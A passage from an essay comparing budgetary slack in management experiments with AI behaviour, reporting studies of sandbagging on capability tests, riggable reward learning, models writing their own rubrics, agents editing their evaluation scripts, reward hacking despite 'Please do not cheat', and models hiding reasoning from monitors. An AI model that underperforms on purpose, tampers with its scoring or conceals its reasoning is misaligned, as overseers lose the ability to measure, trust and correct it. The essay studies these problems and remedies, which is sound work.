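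Douthit and Stevens are more convincing about ordinary firms, where a subordinate seldom knows how one budget affects her boss's pay. But their results only slightly contradict those of Rankin and colleagues. In the condition most like the 2008 experiment, honesty had a weak effect, and each condition had just 15 subordinates. Douthit and Stevens also took the subordinate's salary out of the superior's money, which Rankin and colleagues had not done.

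Superiors in the first Douthit and Stevens experiment rejected between 22% and 34% of proposals, and a rejected project earned nothing for either side. According to agency theory, a superior can earn more by refusing high requests. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, the project brings in 200, and subordinates are entirely selfish. If the superior accepts every request, subordinates always ask for 200 and she earns nothing. If she commits to refusing any request above 100, subordinates with costs below 100 ask for 100. She then earns 100 on half of the projects, or 50 on average, but loses the profitable projects that cost more than 100.

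With partly honest subordinates, the same policy can cost more than it saves. In *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026) added a middle manager between the employee and the owner. Some managers could set a limit in advance, and any budget above it was automatically rejected. This raised employees' honesty from 51% to 65% in a laboratory, and from 49% to 72% when participants took part from home. Yet owners' average income from each employee's project fell from 520 to 370 Lira, the experimental currency, in the laboratory and from 506 to 400 in the remote experiment. If a project brought in 4,000 and an employee asked for 3,700, the owner earned 300 without a limit and nothing with a limit of 3,600.

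Managers also submitted budgets of their own, which owners always approved. Remote managers who set limits for employees became somewhat more honest, and owners earned 114 Lira more from the managers' projects. This almost exactly offset the 106 Lira they lost on the employees' projects. Managers in the laboratory did not become more honest, so owners there were clearly worse off. Approval limits made employees more honest in both settings but did not make owners more money.

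Even without a limit, these employees were much more honest than the managers in the first experiment by Church and colleagues, whose average score in a similar task was never above 0.20. Church and colleagues used an imaginary headquarters, whereas Abdel-Rahim and colleagues had another participant lose the money. This would fit the argument that some apparent honesty is really concern for the other person, though the two groups of students may also have differed in other ways.

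Whether a firm keeps its promises to employees may also affect how honestly they budget. In an experiment described in *Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Budgetary Misreporting*, the organization told employees they would be involved in their budgets, so they expected a full say. When they got less influence than they expected, they misreported more, and they continued to do so after the organization started keeping its word.

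### Students, small sums and simple tasks

Most participants in these experiments were students, and many dealt with strangers they would never knowingly meet again. Researchers often change partners every round so that reputation doesn't affect the results. A real manager may negotiate with the same superior for ten years. That gives her more reason to protect her reputation, but also more time to learn how much padding her superior will accept.

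The sums were also small. In Stevens's experiment, a typical student gave up about 75 cents a round by budgeting honestly. In the main experiment by Church and colleagues, a manager earned 83 cents for every 100 Lira of slack. A person who gives up 75 cents to stay honest might not give up a year's bonus, and might be even less willing to risk her job.

The cost-reporting task also makes lying unusually clear-cut, because the participant knows the exact cost. A sales manager forecasting next year's revenue can choose the more pessimistic of two reasonable assumptions and hardly feel that she is lying. Church and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Christopher Hsee about an appraiser whose fiancé wanted to buy the house being valued. People were more willing to skew the valuation when the house was better than a comparable one in some respects and worse in others. If budgets work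 the same way, laboratory results overstate how honest managers are about uncertain forecasts.

Short experiments may also overstate honesty. In Stevens's experiment, average slack among the students who gave the manager no information rose over the five rounds as more of them chose the maximum. It may not have levelled off by the end.

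## How far the comparison with AI systems holds

No published work seems to compare budgetary slack with AI systems at any length, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures. Some work comes close. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use the branch of economics behind truth-inducing pay schemes to study AI systems that can hide their abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, to companies exploiting legal loopholes. It also compares AI systems that interfere with their own rewards to companies that try to influence the law.

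The parts of a budget negotiation correspond roughly to parts of AI development:

| Budgeting | AI development |
|---|---|
| Subordinate | The model |
| Superior | The developer or an outside evaluator |
| Private information | Capability that the model has not shown |
| Negotiated target | A test, rubric or learned reward that the model can affect |
| Pay and promotion | Reward in training, or permission to operate |

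Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score may come from a test, a rubric (a list of criteria that a grader checks), or a second model trained to predict human judgments. If a model can change any of these through its behaviour, it has some of the influence that a manager has over her budget.

One could also treat the developer as the subordinate and a regulator as the superior. *An introduction to AI sandbagging* describes a hypothetical company, WordMill, that trains its model to do badly on the EU's test of political persuasion so that regulators will let the company release it. WordMill's staff have salaries and deadlines, so their motives are closer to a manager's than a model's would be. Most of the experiments, however, concern the models themselves.

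### Understated capability

*AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". This is close to Young's definition of slack as understated capability. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may face fewer restrictions, just as a manager who seems less capable gets an easier target.

A manager who pads her budget only has to say that she can sell 90, and can then sell 100, whereas a sandbagging model has to do worse on the test itself. The model is more like a factory that holds back output because producing more would raise its next target (the ratchet effect).

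*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note attached to each. According to the note, the task stood in for dangerous capabilities, and evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The researchers then trained the model on artificial documents to believe that the evaluation mattered and that a high score would bring a penalty. On the questions with the note, sandbagging rose from 43% before this training to 96% afterwards.

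The result suggests that a model's beliefs about consequences can strongly affect how much capability it shows, much as the pay scheme affected slack in the laboratory. It doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately gave this model a reason to do so.

Some earlier studies prompted the behaviour even more directly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. A model that obeys is like a manager who submits a low forecast because her boss told her to, which is not budgetary slack. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it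 needed to underperform. This is closer to a budgeting experiment, in which researchers also supply the incentive but let participants decide how to respond.

A low score can have other causes. *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* points out that a model might not know it is capable of a task. Such a model is like a manager who sincerely forecasts 93 and then sells 100. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, on sandbagging-like behaviour in its Claude models, begins with a parent who tells a small child that there are no more raisins. The parent understates what is possible to avoid an argument rather than to get an easier target.

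### Influence over a standard that is still being set

Padding a budget changes the standard before anyone applies it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, formally described how an AI system could do something similar if it tried to maximise its reward while still learning what that reward should be.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The child earns a reward of 10 for following the banker's goal and 1 for following the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning a goal "riggable", because the learner can steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. A sales manager would be doing much the same if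 she could choose which of two market studies her boss read, and picked the more pessimistic one to get an easier target.

If the parents always agree, and each answer is equally likely, the child can expect 5.5 whichever parent it asks. Asking only reveals the answer they share. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process "uninfluenceable".

A process can also be impossible to rig on average and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is still one half, so the process does not count as riggable. But the system gains by switching, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. A head office that checked only whether its targets were right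 on average could miss a similar problem.

Some developers now let models help write the standards used in their training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which the model under training also writes the rubrics. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested rewarding a model for meeting criteria it wrote itself. For each task, the model wrote a rubric and then an answer. A separate model checked the answer against that rubric, one from an existing dataset, or both, depending on the version of the training.

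| Rubrics used for the reward | Rubric quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 71.7 | 53.2 |
| From the dataset | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| The model's own | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| Both | 73.6 | 57.9 |

Rubric quality here means how accurately another model judged answers using the rubrics. Answer quality is the average score on three tests of following instructions.

To keep the model from writing only a few trivial criteria, Yu and colleagues added a reward that was highest for ten criteria and fell to zero at five or fifteen. This discourages very short rubrics, but a model could still write ten easy criteria. When rewards were based only on its own rubrics, the model wrote worse rubrics but better answers. Its answers probably would not have improved so much if it had only learned to set itself trivial standards. Yu and colleagues think the rubrics became cues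 that helped the model write its own answers and were less useful for judging anyone else's. The quality measure can't rule out that the criteria also became somewhat easier.

The danger of easy standards depends on what the developer rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that rewarding a task-writing model only when another model succeeds encourages trivial tasks. But models don't always write trivial tests when they could. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests that a model wrote to check computer programs. Only 0.06% contained a check that was trivially true, and another 7.2% contained no explicit check. On average, programs failed the tests about 37% of the time. However, the model received the results through prompts, so it may have had nothing to gain from an easy test.

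### Tampering with the evaluator

An AI system can also change the result instead of the standard. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked AI agents (models that can take actions, in this case editing files) to improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and text sentiment. The folder each agent worked in also contained the script that calculated its score. The researchers prompted the agents to get a better score and did not mention tampering.

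The agents used two models, TinyLlama and Qwen, with 240 runs for each model under each set of restrictions. The agents tried to change the evaluation in about half the runs. When Atinafu and Cohen calculated the score with a protected copy of the evaluation script, no attempt succeeded, though the median run took about 25–31% longer. The agents never tried to read the hidden test data during training. Scripted attacks that read this data still worked when only the evaluation script was protected, so a developer needs to protect both the script and the data.

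The 50% figure needs some care because Atinafu and Cohen counted any proposed change to the evaluation script as an attempt and combined two agent designs that may have behaved very differently. The rate also depends heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, built to make tampering possible, in which models tampered with their reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials. More recent models have gone much further. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other organisations in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

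Evaluator tampering is more like falsifying the accounts than negotiating a budget. A manager who makes 95 sales but reports 100 leaves her target unchanged and misstates her result, and an auditor can find the five missing sales. Atinafu and Cohen could likewise recalculate the score and compare it with the reported one. An auditor would find no such discrepancy if the manager had instead bargained her target down to 93 and reported her 95 sales accurately.

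### Gaming an evaluation and weakening it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses economic models of employees with several tasks to distinguish two ways an AI system can game its evaluation. In the "Goodhart regime", the system puts too much effort into whatever a fixed evaluation measures. In the "Campbell regime", the system also makes its work harder to evaluate.

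Suppose a model divides 100 units of effort between the formatting and the accuracy of a report. Both matter equally to the developer, but the evaluation only measures formatting. Let the quality of each be the square root of the effort spent on it, and suppose the model gives equal weight to its score and to the developer's real goal. Under Wang and Huang's formula, it spends 80 units on formatting and 20 on accuracy. Total quality is 13.4, compared with 14.1 if it had split its effort evenly.

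Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of distortion occurs whenever an evaluation leaves something out and the score influences behaviour. They also prove that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as an agent gets more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 tools in 4,950. The second result assumes that a fixed fraction of these pairs need their own evaluation, which may be too pessimistic.

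The move to the Campbell regime is only a conjecture, for which Wang and Huang give a partial argument but no full proof. They suggest that above some level of capability, a system would gain more by weakening its evaluation than by working harder, and the developer could end up worse off with a more capable model. The evidence on the simpler question of whether more capable models hack more often is mixed. Rogero cites two studies that generally found more hacking in more capable models, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found less.

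Budgetary slack doesn't fit neatly into either regime. Padding a budget changes the standard, whereas the Goodhart regime assumes a fixed one. The Campbell regime better describes a manager who makes her costs so complicated that finance can't challenge them. Evaluator tampering falls outside both, because Wang and Huang define the Campbell regime to exclude changes to the evaluator's code.

### Evidence that models are more candid than managers

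In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave models a clear reason to mislead. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, who had to estimate the number. The model scored best if the estimate was too high by a stated amount, such as 0.12. The full study made 39,569 calls to eight models.

Economic theory predicts that a sender in this position will be vague. With a bias of 0.12, the most it could credibly communicate is whether the number is above or below 0.26. Instead, the models typically added the bias to the true number. If the number was 0.50, they reported 0.62, and a receiver who had learned the pattern could subtract 0.12. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged about 0.82 at this bias, compared with the predicted 0.18. That average excludes one model that often failed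 to follow the required format.

This is the kind of padding that is easiest to correct. Hasani Balyani and colleagues don't conclude that the models are honest. Vagueness would not have improved the models' scores against a receiver who knew the pattern, so the experiment can't show what they would do when vagueness would raise their scores.

In an experiment reported in *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models played a chief financial officer deciding whether to end a policy of biased reporting. Investors already knew about the bias and corrected for it, so switching to honest reporting might temporarily mislead them. An honest manager faces a similar problem when her boss expects padding in her budget and corrects for it. The models had a stronger preference for truthful reporting than the people did, and pressure from management made the people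 more indecisive.

Both experiments asked models what to report, whereas Atinafu and Cohen gave agents a score to improve and the means to change it. A model could report candidly and still tamper with its score, so a developer shouldn't take truthful answers as evidence that an editable evaluation is safe.

### Permission, conscience and training

Rubric-writing is the closest AI equivalent to participative budgeting, because the developer has asked the model to help set the standard, just as a firm invites its managers to negotiate their budgets. The firm may also knowingly grant its managers some slack. The comparison is weaker when a model fails a safety test or rewrites the script that scores it, because nobody invited the model to do either.

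Managers also have careers to protect, and the budgeting experiments suggest that many of them dislike lying. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* warns that similar behaviour in people and AI agents doesn't show that they share a psychological mechanism. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes a similar position, using theories of human crime to generate hypotheses about reward hacking without claiming that machines are offenders.

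Appeals to conscience may work differently on AI systems than on managers. Church and colleagues found that managers budgeted much more honestly when they learned that an assistant wanted them to. Rogero reproduces results from the evaluator METR, which in 2025 tested how adding various instructions to a task affected reward hacking. It occurred in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, although some of these differences may be due to chance.

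A model's behaviour may also come from training, without any wish for an easy target. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways such behaviour could arise. A model might understand that its score affects how people will treat it later. Alternatively, developers might repeatedly retrain or discard models whose misconduct they detect and keep those whose misconduct they miss. The surviving models would then misbehave mainly when oversight was weak, even if none had planned to. Budgetary slack requires intent by definition, so behaviour that arose in the second way would only look like slack.

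### Which budgeting remedies carry over

Better-informed evaluators should help with AI systems, as knowledgeable finance staff did with budgets. An evaluator can repeat a test many times and often read the model's written reasoning. Rogero reports that monitoring this reasoning helps detect reward hacking, but that training models on the monitor's judgments can teach them to hide their reasoning while they continue to hack. This side effect resembles the short-term thinking that Van der Stede found in tightly controlled firms.

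Independent benchmarks also transfer well to AI systems when the problem is influence over the standard. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a model for writing practice tasks that push another model's training toward a separate, fixed set of problems. The task-writer's prompts do not include those problems. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), automatically generated rubrics rewarded answers that broke fixed rules of evidence in 8–26% of cases, while rubrics faithful to those rules did so in 0 of 45. A sample of 45 could easily miss a true rate of several per cent, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that a model training on its own proposed tasks collapsed irreversibly unless those tasks were filtered, however the rewards were designed. However, a fixed external test does not protect against sandbagging, because a model can deliberately fail that test too.

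Jensen's proposal to separate forecasts from rewards is harder to apply. Developers test for dangerous capabilities to decide whether and how to release a model, so the result has to have consequences. They could still ask a model the same questions in high-stakes and low-stakes tests, as in the design of *Propensities Please*. If the model does much better when nothing seems to depend on its answers, the evaluator has good reason to suspect sandbagging.

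Truth-inducing rewards work only under certain conditions. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can hide a capability but can't fake one, and that a developer sets limits on what the model may do after testing it. Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A weaker model can spend at most 70 and a stronger one 100, and one of them tends to overspend by 10 and the other by 40. If the developer knew which was which, it would choose these limits:

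| | Stronger model overspends by 40 | Stronger model overspends by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the weaker model | 70 | 60 |
| Limit for the stronger model | 60 | 90 |

In the first case, the stronger model can raise its limit from 60 to 70 by posing as the weaker one. The developer's best option is to set one limit for both, so testing achieves nothing. In the second case, the stronger model would lose by sandbagging and the weaker one can't pass the harder test, so the developer does as well as if it already knew their capabilities. Testing is therefore less useful in the more worrying case, where more capable models are also less aligned with what the developer wants.

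The assumption that models can't fake capability is also doubtful. Rogero cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, in which an auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer. Rewarding a model costs a developer almost nothing, whereas a firm has to pay its managers. But the developer can't be sure what the model has learned to pursue in training, while Weitzman could assume that a factory manager wanted a larger bonus.
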